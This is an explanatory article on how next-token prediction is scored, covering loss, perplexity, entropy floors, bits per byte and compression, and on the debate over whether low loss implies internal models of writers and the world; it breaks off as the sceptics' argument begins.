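# Next-token prediction accuracy as evidence of world and person modelling, and as a measure of capability

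## How next-token prediction works and how it is scored

A language model is a computer program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers make one by running a neural network over an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and adjusting it until its predictions fit the text. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude all start out this way. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, a good prediction score shows about the program. A program that predicts people's writing well might contain a detailed model of the writers and their world, or it might get most of its score from surface patterns such as grammar and stock phrases. Weighing the evidence for each possibility requires knowing what the score measures.

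### Tokens and probabilities

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. The network uses the text so far to compute a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Almost all the probability should fall on one token after "The capital of France is", but it should be spread over many tokens after "The story begins with".

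A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Aboulalaâ warns against the phrase "the next best word", which people often use to describe what these systems predict. A chatbot usually picks a token from the list by a weighted random draw, but scoring leaves that step out. To score a model, an evaluator feeds it the opening of an existing text and looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The evaluator then moves one token along and repeats, always supplying the real text as context, regardless of what the model would have guessed. Researchers have also tested people this way. Multiplying the model's probabilities for each token gives its probability for the whole text. Listing every possible text with its probability would be impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens.

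Training uses the same comparison. The training program works out how each of the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, affects the probability of the tokens that followed. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises that probability, then repeats this with the next batch of text. Aboulalaâ notes that no term in this objective refers to the world or to truth. If a network ends up with a model of Paris or of a particular novelist, training produced that model only because it helped predict the tokens.

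### Loss, perplexity and top-1 accuracy

The standard score starts from the *surprise* at each token, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and each halving of *p* adds one bit. The *loss*, or cross-entropy, is the average surprise over all *T* tokens of a text, and lower is better:

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

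*Perplexity* restates the loss as a number of equally likely options: 2 to the power of the loss in bits.

Suppose a model gives the true tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The loss is their average, 2 bits per token, and the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if the model had faced four equally likely options each time. Many papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), but the choice of unit doesn't affect how models rank.

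A predictor minimises its expected log loss by stating the probabilities it believes. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time. A forecaster who states 90% for heads will average a loss of 0.47 bits per toss. Stating 99% raises the average to 0.68 bits, because the occasional tail is penalised heavily, and stating 51% raises it to 0.98 bits. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Aboulalaâ adds that, up to rescaling, the log loss is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the event that happened.

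*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of tokens for which the model's most likely guess was right. It is easier to explain than loss but cruder, because it ignores most of the model's output. The forecasters who state 51%, 90% and 99% for heads all have a top-1 accuracy of 90%, since all of them would guess heads every time.

The two measures can rank two models in opposite orders. For example, on a text of ten tokens, model A's top guess might be right on six, each time with probability 0.5, but on the other four it gives the true token a probability of only 1/1024. Model B's top guess might be right on five, also with probability 0.5, and on the other five it gives the true token a probability of 0.25.

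| | Top-1 accuracy | Total surprise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 6 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 46 bits | 4.6 bits per token |
| Model B | 50% | 5 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 15 bits | 1.5 bits per token |

A phone keyboard that shows one suggestion would do better with Model A. Model B is the better predictor for nearly every other purpose, because its errors are mild. Researchers who refer to a language model's prediction accuracy without naming a measure usually mean the loss.

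### The entropy floor

The best forecast for a fair coin is 50% heads, which scores 1 bit per toss and a top-1 accuracy of 50%. More intelligence or more data on past tosses would not improve these scores, although measuring the coin's spin in mid-air would, because it gives the predictor more information about the toss. Text also limits how well any predictor can do, because a writer could nearly always have continued in more than one way.

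Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out the standard decomposition. Write *P* for the true probabilities of the next token given the context, and *Q* for the model's. Then

expected loss = entropy of *P* + divergence of *Q* from *P*

The entropy is the average surprise of a predictor whose probabilities match *P* exactly. It is called the *entropy floor* because even a perfect predictor has this much loss. The divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or excess entropy) is the extra loss from the model's errors. It is never negative, and it is zero only if *Q* matches *P*. For the 90% coin the floor is 0.47 bits, so the forecaster who states 51% has an average loss of 0.47 bits from the coin's randomness plus 0.51 from the bad forecast.

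The same loss can therefore reflect either unavoidable uncertainty or a model's error. Arora and Goyal use a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Any competent reader asked who feared violence would answer, with no uncertainty, that the councilmen did, so the lowest possible loss is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators scores 1 bit. A perfect predictor of a fair coin gets the same score, but here the whole bit is error, and removing it takes some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

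The trouble is that nobody can read the split off the loss itself. Arora and Goyal stress that a corpus contains only one continuation of each passage, so separating the floor from the model's error requires outside knowledge of how people might have continued. What researchers can do is extrapolate. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 in many sizes, the fitted loss in nats per token was

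loss = 1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

with *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.61 is the estimated floor, equal to about 2.3 bits or a perplexity of 5. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86 nats, of which the floor makes up 87%. Small changes in the total can thus hide large changes in the part that reflects the model. Multiplying both *N* and *D* by ten roughly halves the excess while the headline loss moves by only a few percent. The estimate itself deserves some caution. It depends on the tokenizer, and it assumes that ever larger models of this type would converge on the true distribution.

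The floor, or lowest achievable loss, on English text also depends on how much context the predictor can see. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) defines this floor relative to a context length, and a longer context can lower it but never raise it. For example, someone who has read a whole correspondence can predict what comes next better than someone who has read only its last line.

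### Bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides the text. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens, and a model predicts them with a loss of 2 bits each. A second tokenizer cuts the same passage into 80 longer tokens, and another model predicts those with a loss of 2.5 bits each. Both models have a total loss of 200 bits, but their perplexities are 4 and 5.7, which makes the first model look better. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias of token-level perplexity against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

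*Bits per byte* repairs the comparison by dividing the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss in bits per token

Both models in the example score 0.5. The number of bytes depends only on the text, so the denominator is the same for every tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the formula to compare models that read single bytes with models that read ordinary tokens, on 18,523 held-out documents from sources including books, Reddit, Wikipedia and code.

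Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this with untrained models in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary of *V* tokens, so its loss is log₂ *V* bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, an untrained model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size is 504 with a tokenizer built for Hindi text and 117,000 with one built for Russian. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

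Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third property, so a tokenizer can give a model an advantage before training, though that advantage may not last through training. Bits per byte is still an exact count of the bits that a model and its tokenizer together need for a text, which is what most comparisons require. But a small gap between models with different tokenizers is weak evidence that one network has learned more than the other.

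### Prediction as compression

Bits are also the unit of file sizes, and the connection is exact. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any predictor into a lossless compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the actual first token, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and so on. In the earlier example, the interval shrinks to a half, then to a quarter of that, then to an eighth of that, leaving a width of 1/64.

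Any number inside the final slice identifies the text. Writing one takes about as many binary digits as the number of times the starting interval must be halved to reach the slice's width. Here that is six, which is also the sum of the tokens' surprises, 1 + 2 + 3. A receiver with the same model can rebuild the slices and read the tokens back. A token of probability *p* therefore takes about −log₂ *p* bits, and rounding adds less than two bits to the whole message, so lower loss on a text means a smaller file.

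Delétang and colleagues tested this on the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compressed them to 8.3% of their original size, or about 0.66 bits per byte. The compression program gzip reduced them to 32.3%, or 48.1% when limited to the same 2,048-byte chunks as the model. With Chinchilla, random data ended up slightly larger than the original, at 100.8%, because random bytes contain no pattern to exploit and their entropy floor is therefore their full size.

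The 8.3% excludes Chinchilla's parameters, which take up 140 times as much space as the billion bytes of text, so using the model to compress a file this small would not save disk space. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so memorization may account for part of the result.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a continuation to a file makes the compressed file *k* bits longer, one can assign that continuation a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. This makes gzip, which works largely by finding repeated strings, a language model, though a poor one. When Delétang and colleagues had both programs continue images row by row, neither output was coherent, but gzip's was much noisier.

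### Base models and post-training

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Its probabilities estimate what would come next in the kind of writing it learned from, and scoring them against real text is a fair test.

The assistants and agents that people use have gone through *post-training*, which is later training by examples, preferences or rewards. One common form raises the average reward of the model's answers while penalising the model for moving away from its original version. In the ideal solution given by Aboulalaâ, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. The result is still a probability distribution over text, but it no longer estimates what people would write, because it favours answers with high rewards.

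According to Aboulalaâ, this also makes the model overconfident in its token predictions, because it puts more probability on the preferred responses without becoming correspondingly more accurate. A higher loss after post-training is therefore not evidence that the system has become less capable.

### World models, person models and probes

A *world model* is internal structure that represents the states of some domain and how they change, and that the system uses. The domain can be as small as a board game. A *person model* is internal structure that represents a particular writer's traits, knowledge, aims or situation, and that the system uses. Both definitions concern what happens inside the network, so a good score alone does not satisfy them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a lookup table of tic-tac-toe move sequences.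 The table could predict every next board perfectly, but calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful.

Li and colleagues propose criteria that an experimenter can check, though they cover only the representation of states and leave aside how states change. There must be a simple function, for example a linear one, that takes the network's internal activity to the state of the world. Three further conditions keep the definition from being trivial:

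- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function gets the state straight from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of geography, so finding such a map inside a network may reveal more about the data than about the network.
- It is *emergent* if the state cannot simply be read off the output. A network trained to label sentiment will of course represent sentiment.
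- It is *causal* if changing the representation changes what the network does.

The usual tool for finding such a function is a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a chosen fact from a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text). *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) gives an early example. A network was trained to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for which were favourable, and reached 1.12 bits per byte. A threshold on just one of its 4,096 units sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all the units. Li and colleagues treat this unit as a model of the reviewer's state of mind, which makes it a very simple person model.

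High probe accuracy shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, lists several ways to be misled. The probe may have picked up something that is only correlated with the fact of interest, as word frequency is with part of speech. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later stages. Or the probe may be powerful enough to find patterns in noise. Researchers can partly address this last problem by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does.

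Showing that a network uses the information a probe finds requires an *intervention*, in which the experimenter changes the activations and observes the output. One method erases the direction the probe found and checks whether performance drops. Another copies the relevant activity from one input into another and checks whether the output changes to match. Radford and colleagues used a simpler intervention, holding the sentiment unit at a fixed value while the network wrote. One value produced very positive reviews and the other produced negative ones, although some negative reviews still contained a positive sentence. The unit therefore affects what the network writes, as well as encoding sentiment.

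Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave a small Llama model five worked examples of a task, such as putting words into capitals, followed by a new case to solve. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activations at the last token of the examples. Replacing the activations at that position with those from a different task never switched the model to the other task, at any of its 28 layers. But replacing them at all the example tokens at once, in one early layer, switched it up to 96% of the time for the best-matched pair of tasks, and about 17% of the time on average across all pairs. The model had spread the information over many positions. So a probe can be perfectly accurate on activations that make no difference on their own, and a failed intervention at one position leaves open whether the network uses the same information elsewhere.

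## The argument that predicting exact text requires modelling the writer and the world

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it released the language model GPT-4, is the best-known advocate of the view that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it. He made the case in March 2023, the day after that release, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He described text as "a projection of the world" and argued that a network can compress the correlations between words really well only by learning some representation of the process behind them, even if training may look like teaching it only those correlations.

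Sutskever extended this to people in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so he thought a good enough predictor could deduce these from the text. Patel had asked whether a program that learns to predict people could ever outperform them. Sutskever thought it could, to a fair degree, by extrapolating from what it had learned about ordinary people. A user could ask what a person of exceptional insight would do, and the program could work out an answer even if nobody that insightful had ever lived.

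Another of his examples, from a 2019 talk quoted in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), is a murder mystery. Near the end of the book, the next words are the criminal's name. A program that can predict the name from the evidence must have worked out who did it. Predicting the book is harder than writing it in this respect because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, the author may never have made that inference. An author can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards.

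### Cases in which predicting is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a general argument on this difference. He was answering people who believed that a system trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. He asked readers to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether that would take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. He gave several cases in which it would.

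Yudkowsky used prime factors to show that predicting a text may take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The page's author only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a reader who sees the product and must predict the primes has to factor it. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky did not expect GPTs (OpenAI's series of language models) to do it.

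A hash function turns a text into a string of characters that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. Some web pages show a hash followed by the original text. Someone faking such a page would choose the text first and then compute its hash, but a predictor reading from left to right meets the hash first. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* added that a model trained on such pages will write its own with a random-looking hash and then an unrelated text. Training rewards the model for assigning accurate probabilities to other people's pages, which is a different skill from writing a convincing page.

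The next words in a news story depend on what happened that day, and those in a paper's results section depend on how the experiment came out. Perhaps no human could have predicted the event or the result.

People may spend hours writing a passage, but the network has to predict each token in the passage in a fixed number of computational steps. Yudkowsky put that number at around 200 for GPT-4.

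People make mistakes, and a predictor is more accurate if it can anticipate them. Anticipating another person's mistakes requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky compared such a predictor to an actress playing the person. She would reproduce the person's errors, but that would not show she was prone to them herself. By the same reasoning, a mistake in a base model's output is weak evidence about what the model could have computed.

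Yudkowsky imagined a person who is asked to make up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." A mind that has heard the first three words, and perhaps read the speaker's entire social media history, assigns a 20% probability to "mongo" coming next. He said explicitly that GPTs were not at this level. The speaker needs no skill, since any word would have done, but the predictor has to reconstruct much of the speaker's state of mind. He guessed that most of the predictor's work would be figuring out exactly who is talking, and that speaking as that person would add only a little more.

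A later example comes from *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering. The transcript records the answer but not the thinking. Predicting the answer involves predicting how the professor will understand the question, what they know, and how they will apply that knowledge. The supplement argues that a system that can predict a new answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

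The professor is a more useful case than the primes, because much ordinary writing gives a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Whether a model needs that reasoning depends on how exact its prediction must be. If a physics student could narrow the answer to three equally plausible options, a model that gives each a third of the probability has a surprise of 1.6 bits without having done the professor's reasoning. Doing that reasoning would lower the surprise by at most 1.6 bits. Working out how much each hidden thought or fact can contribute to the score helps in judging what Sutskever's and Yudkowsky's cases establish.

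### The prediction as a sum over writers

Let *h* stand for one hypothesis about who is writing and in what situation. For any complete list of hypotheses that exclude one another, the rules of probability give

*P*(next token | text so far) = Σ *P*(*h* | text so far) × *P*(next token | text so far, *h*)

Each term multiplies how likely a hypothesis is, given the text, by how likely the token would be if the hypothesis were true.

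For example, suppose an email reads "The flat is on the ninth floor, so take the", and the next word will be either "lift" or "elevator". The email so far makes it 80% likely that the writer is British and 20% likely that the writer is American. A British writer would use "lift" 90% of the time and an American 10% of the time. The probability of "lift" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the next word is "lift", Bayes' rule raises the probability that the writer is British to 0.72/0.74, or 97%, which the predictor uses for the rest of the email.

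The hypotheses can be as detailed as one likes, covering what the writer knows, what the writer wants from the reader, or which suspect committed the murder. A perfect predictor's probabilities must equal the right-hand side of the formula for every such list of hypotheses. This is the precise sense in which its predictions take account of the writer and the world.

### What a hidden fact is worth in bits

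Knowing a fact improves a prediction only if it changes the probabilities. For a perfect predictor, the average number of bits saved by being told a fact *F* before reading a text *T* is the mutual information between them:

*I*(*F*; *T*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *F*)

*H*(*T*) is the entropy of the whole text, and *H*(*T* | *F*) is its entropy given the fact *F*. In the email, the choice between "lift" and "elevator" has an entropy of 0.83 bits when the writer's nationality is uncertain and 0.47 bits when it is known, so knowing the nationality reduces the entropy by 0.36 bits on average.

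The mutual information between a fact and the text cannot exceed the fact's entropy. If the writer has an 80% chance of being one nationality and a 20% chance of being the other, that entropy is 0.72 bits. Learning the nationality can therefore save a perfect predictor at most 0.72 bits on average over the rest of the email, however long it is. After enough words like "lift", the predictor will have inferred the nationality without being told. A flawed predictor that misses such clues could gain more from learning it.

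Knowing the speaker can reduce the surprise on a single word by much more than the average. If a predictor with no information about the speaker gives "mongo" a probability of one in a million, its surprise is log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky's imagined mind gives the word a probability of 20%, so its surprise is log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, which is 17.6 bits less.

The informed predictor saves 17.6 bits only when its guess is right. If 20% is an accurate estimate, the speaker will say something else four times out of five. The informed predictor then does 0.32 bits worse than the ignorant one, because it had only 80% of its probability left for all the other words. Its average gain is therefore 0.2 × 17.6 − 0.8 × 0.32, or about 3.3 bits.

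Even 17.6 bits is a small part of the score for all but very short texts. The fitted formula for the Chinchilla models gives a loss of about 2.7 bits per token at 70 billion parameters, or 2,700 bits for a thousand tokens, of which 17.6 bits is less than 1%. The share is smaller still in the murder mystery. With ten equally likely suspects, knowing the criminal's name lowers the loss by 3.3 bits at the reveal. At the same rate per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens has a total loss of about 270,000 bits, so solving the murder would improve the score on the book by roughly one part in 80,000.

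### The cost of not being told who is writing

A model of a writer can help predict every sentence the writer produces, so modelling writers is more useful than these small numbers might suggest. A simple bound shows how much this matters compared with knowing the writer's identity.

Suppose a predictor already has a separate model of each of *N* writers, and one of them wrote the text. The predictor does not know which, so it starts by giving each writer a weight of 1/*N*. It predicts each token with the sum over writers and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each one. Multiplying its predictions together gives the probability of the whole text:

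*Q*(text) = (1/*N*) × [*P*₁(text) + *P*₂(text) + … + *P*ₙ(text)]

Here *P*₁ is the probability from the first writer's model, and so on up to the last writer. None of these probabilities is negative, so the bracket is at least as large as the true writer's term alone:

*Q*(text) ≥ *P*(text | true writer) / *N*

Taking −log₂ of both sides turns this into a statement about surprise:

total surprise ≤ total surprise if told the writer + log₂ *N*

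With a million writers, log₂ *N* is 19.9 bits, so a predictor with a model of every writer loses at most about 20 bits over the whole text, however long it is, by not being told who is writing. If the predictor starts by giving some writers more weight than others, the limit is −log₂ of the true writer's starting weight.

A predictor with no such models is in a different position. Suppose it treats everybody as an average writer, and this costs it 0.1 bits per token compared with a model of the actual writer. (The 0.1 is only for illustration.) It never stops paying:

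| Length of text | Extra surprise with a million writer models | Extra surprise with one average model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | at most 19.9 bits | 10 bits |
| 1,000 tokens | at most 19.9 bits | 100 bits |
| 100,000 tokens | at most 19.9 bits | 10,000 bits |

On a short text, the bound is too loose to show which predictor will do better. After about 200 tokens, the predictor with a million models is certain to do better, and its advantage grows as the text gets longer.

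So a predictor benefits mainly from having a model of the writer, and very little from learning the writer's name. A stranger's name would not help a predictor that knew nothing about the stranger. Yudkowsky's imagined mind could save 17.6 bits on "mongo" because it had read the speaker's history. This is good support for Sutskever's view, since it means that knowledge about the kind of person writing keeps improving predictions throughout a long text.

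However, the bound assumes that the million models already exist, and it doesn't show that training will produce them. If the true writer isn't among them, the bound guarantees only a total loss within 20 bits of that of the listed model that fits the text best. It also doesn't measure computation. Running a million models side by side and reweighting them after every token would take an enormous amount of computation, so Yudkowsky can be right that identifying the speaker is hard, even though not being told who it is adds so few bits to the loss.

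### Bits saved and difficulty of inference

An easy inference can save many more bits than a very hard one. For example, if a forum post quotes an earlier post of 100 tokens in full, a program that recognises the quotation saves most of the roughly 270 bits it would otherwise need to encode those tokens.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, tested Yudkowsky's example of prime factors on neural networks. They generated 100 million lines, each with two primes below 100,000 followed by their product, and trained two copies of a network with about 405 million parameters. One copy read the lines forwards and the other read them backwards, so the second saw the product first and then had to predict the larger prime.

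The product determines both primes, so a perfect predictor that had read it would have zero loss on them. Without the product, the larger prime has an entropy of 8.98 nats, or 13.0 bits. After reading the product, the backward-reading copy of the network still had a loss of 8.41 nats, or 12.1 bits, on the larger prime, so it had extracted less than one of the 13 bits available. Once it had also seen the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, so it had learned something close to division. The forward-reading copy predicted the primes as well as possible and learned to multiply them, though imperfectly. Its total loss was about 22 nats per line, compared with about 30 for the backward-reading copy.

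The network was small and had a fixed amount of computation for each token. An ordinary program can factor numbers of this size almost instantly by trying every prime below 100,000. The experiment therefore shows that a large potential saving in bits was not enough to make this network learn the inference required.

Finzi and colleagues give a formal version of this argument. In standard information theory, the total surprise of two pieces of text is the same in either order. They prove that this is not true for predictors with limited computing time, assuming that one-way permutations exist. These are reversible functions that are easy to compute but hard to undo. A limited predictor can do well when a random input comes before the function's output, but its total surprise is higher when the output comes first, by a margin that grows faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

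They also measured how the computation needed for an inference grows with the amount of missing information. They applied a simple scrambling rule four times to strings of 32 bits, hid some of the input bits, and trained a language model to predict the output from the rest. With *h* bits hidden, the lowest achievable loss on the output is *h* bits, and the model reached it. But the computation it needed grew exponentially with *h*, as it would if the model had to try all 2ʰ possible values of the hidden bits and discard those that did not fit.

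The same arithmetic applies to hashes. If a hash was computed from ten random lower-case letters, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible originals, and finding the right one saves 47 bits. If the original is known to be either "yes" or "no", a predictor that can compute hashes can save one bit by checking just two candidates.

In another experiment by Finzi and colleagues, the inference was easy enough to learn. They generated sequences of 512 symbols in which each symbol depended only on the one before it, according to a random table of probabilities. They showed the model part of the table and hid the rest. The model learned to use the visible part directly and to estimate the hidden part from the symbols that had already appeared, and it reached the theoretical loss for a predictor that does both. The program that generated the sequences could look up every probability, so it never estimated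 any. This is a toy setting, but it is direct evidence for the core of Yudkowsky's argument, because prediction training gave the network a skill that was absent from the process that generated its data.

How hard a prediction feels is a poor guide to its effect on the score. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the letters of English text forwards and backwards. Guessing backwards seemed much harder to them, but they scored only slightly worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found only a small gap in neural networks. Their 405-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.88 nats per token on English read forwards and 2.90 backwards.

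### The dispute over whether the task is harder than being human

Near the end of his post, Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human. Much of the criticism in the replies concerned this sentence.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argued in a reply to Yudkowsky that the comparison fails because human brains face an unlimited prediction task too. Brains work partly to reduce their errors in predicting sensory signals. Doing this perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. The physicists who discovered the Higgs boson, for instance, had to predict the combined readings from a vast number of particle collisions. In Kulveit's view, people and GPTs have equally general tasks, but differ in which data they predict, how they are built and how much computation they can use.

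*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay from 2026, develops the same comparison. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain organises itself by constantly predicting its next sensory input, so a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The essay concludes that a training objective does not describe what goes on inside the trained system. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum, not about reproduction. When researchers at Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts line breaks, they found that it tracks its position in the line with spiral-shaped patterns of activity in a six-dimensional space, which nobody could have inferred from the objective. The essay uses this point against people who dismiss language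 models as just next-token predictors, but it is equally a reason not to infer rich internal models from the objective alone.

Kulveit also objected that we can learn little about a system from the difficulty of the task it attempts. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he offered readers a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, an open problem in computer science, and asked whether the offer had made them any smarter. One reader replied that by sitting in a quiet room, they had at least predicted their own sensory input rather well for those five minutes. The reader meant this as a criticism of Kulveit's analogy with brains, but it also shows how a predictor can score well on a task of unlimited difficulty by doing well on its easy parts.

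Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, made a similar objection with a variant of rock paper scissors. Each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. But a program can win a third of its games without learning anything about encryption, because random moves win that often. Christiano thought it was probably much easier to match GPT-4's loss at predicting text than to match human performance on the tasks humans face.

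Kulveit was especially doubtful about the "mongo" example. He argued that a mind with limited resources would not put much effort into predicting a list of random words, because inverting the process that generated them is so hard. Similarly, he argued that the simplest way to predict a systematic human error is often to emulate the process that led to it, whereas predicting a random slip is more like predicting lottery numbers.

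Yudkowsky replied that his critics had misread the comparison. He meant that human-level ability is not enough to solve the prediction task, so the human origin of the text does not limit the ability the task requires. He was not claiming that predicting text perfectly is harder than doing perfectly whatever a brain does. In the later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he endorsed a reader's restatement along these lines. A model with human-level ability would still have a loss above the entropy floor. Better inference would lower that loss, so training would continue to reward it.

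That reading leaves little to dispute. Kulveit agreed that training on human text does not cap a system at human level, though he still thought the post's reasoning did not establish this. Christiano agreed too and expected such systems to become much smarter than humans in the limit. But the reader whose restatement Yudkowsky endorsed also noted that the same holds for practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. The claim refutes the idea of a ceiling at human level but provides no estimate of how far above or below that level a given model will get.

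Two commenters also disagreed about how well a predictor would perform if someone used it to act. One, titotal, pointed out that a network trained only on human chess games would learn to predict the world champion's moves, and would then lose to Stockfish, a chess program built to win. The other, Tom Shlomi, answered that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the training data names the winner before listing the moves, a user can write that White wins and let the predictor supply the moves. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor could produce superhuman play this way. Titotal replied that this would still be pattern matching on human games. Titotal's doubt has some merit, because White won many human games through Black's mistakes, and an accurate predictor would include those mistakes.

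### What follows for perfect and actual predictors

A perfect predictor gives the true probabilities in every context. If one version of a mystery has clues pointing to the butler and another has clues pointing to the cook, the predictor's probabilities for the culprit's name must differ between the two by exactly the right amount. In principle it could do this with a lookup table, like the one for tic-tac-toe that Li and colleagues describe. But there are far more possible hundred-token texts than atoms in the observable universe, so no physical system could store the table. The predictor would have to compute its probabilities, and everything about the writer and the world that affects the true probabilities would have to affect that computation.

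This substantial conclusion is most of what Sutskever claimed, but it leaves open how the computation is organised. The sum over writers is an identity between probabilities, and a system can reach the correct total without computing the separate terms. The formula holds equally well if the total is split by genre, decade or the writer's mood. A perfect predictor would behave as if it had weighed every possible writer, but whether it contained anything resembling a model of a person would depend on how it was built.

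The entropy floor limits even a perfect predictor. If nothing in the preceding text or the speaker's history helps predict the fourth invented word, the predictor will not assign "mongo" a probability anywhere near 20%.

The argument does not apply to an actual model with a low loss. A model that never identifies the murderer loses about 3.3 bits per murder novel, too little to notice in an average over millions of documents. Training reduces loss in whatever way the network can find, and an imperfect predictor can use many shortcuts. The backward-reading network of Papadopoulos and colleagues could have reduced its loss by 13 bits on every line by factoring, but reduced it by less than one. For each hidden fact, one therefore has to ask how many bits inferring it would save across the training text and whether the network is able to infer it.

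In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano distinguished two ways a model might reach correct conclusions. It might do its most useful thinking first and base its predictions of people's words on the results, or the useful thinking might happen only because the model is predicting how people reason. He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of a news story's outcome with the forecast it reaches by predicting the words of a person reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the written-out reasoning leads to better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people have written down, which help the model for the same reason they help people.

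Christiano thought that each method was better in some ways. Direct prediction draws on much unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack, while imitating human reasoning seemed to him the most useful way to apply models to most economically important work. A model that predicted almost perfectly would gain almost nothing from copying human steps, apart from a little extra computation. But he expected AI to transform the world well before any model predicted that well, and until then he considered how the two methods compare an empirical question.

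## The argument that good prediction can come without such models

A predictor can fail to identify the murderer in every murder mystery and lose almost nothing on its average score. Sceptics argue that the same is true of most of what texts are about. The strongest version of their argument is that a program could predict people's messages accurately without connecting any word to the thing it stands for.

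### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) based a version of this argument on the distinction between form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between those forms and something outside language, in particular what the speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, however much text it is given.

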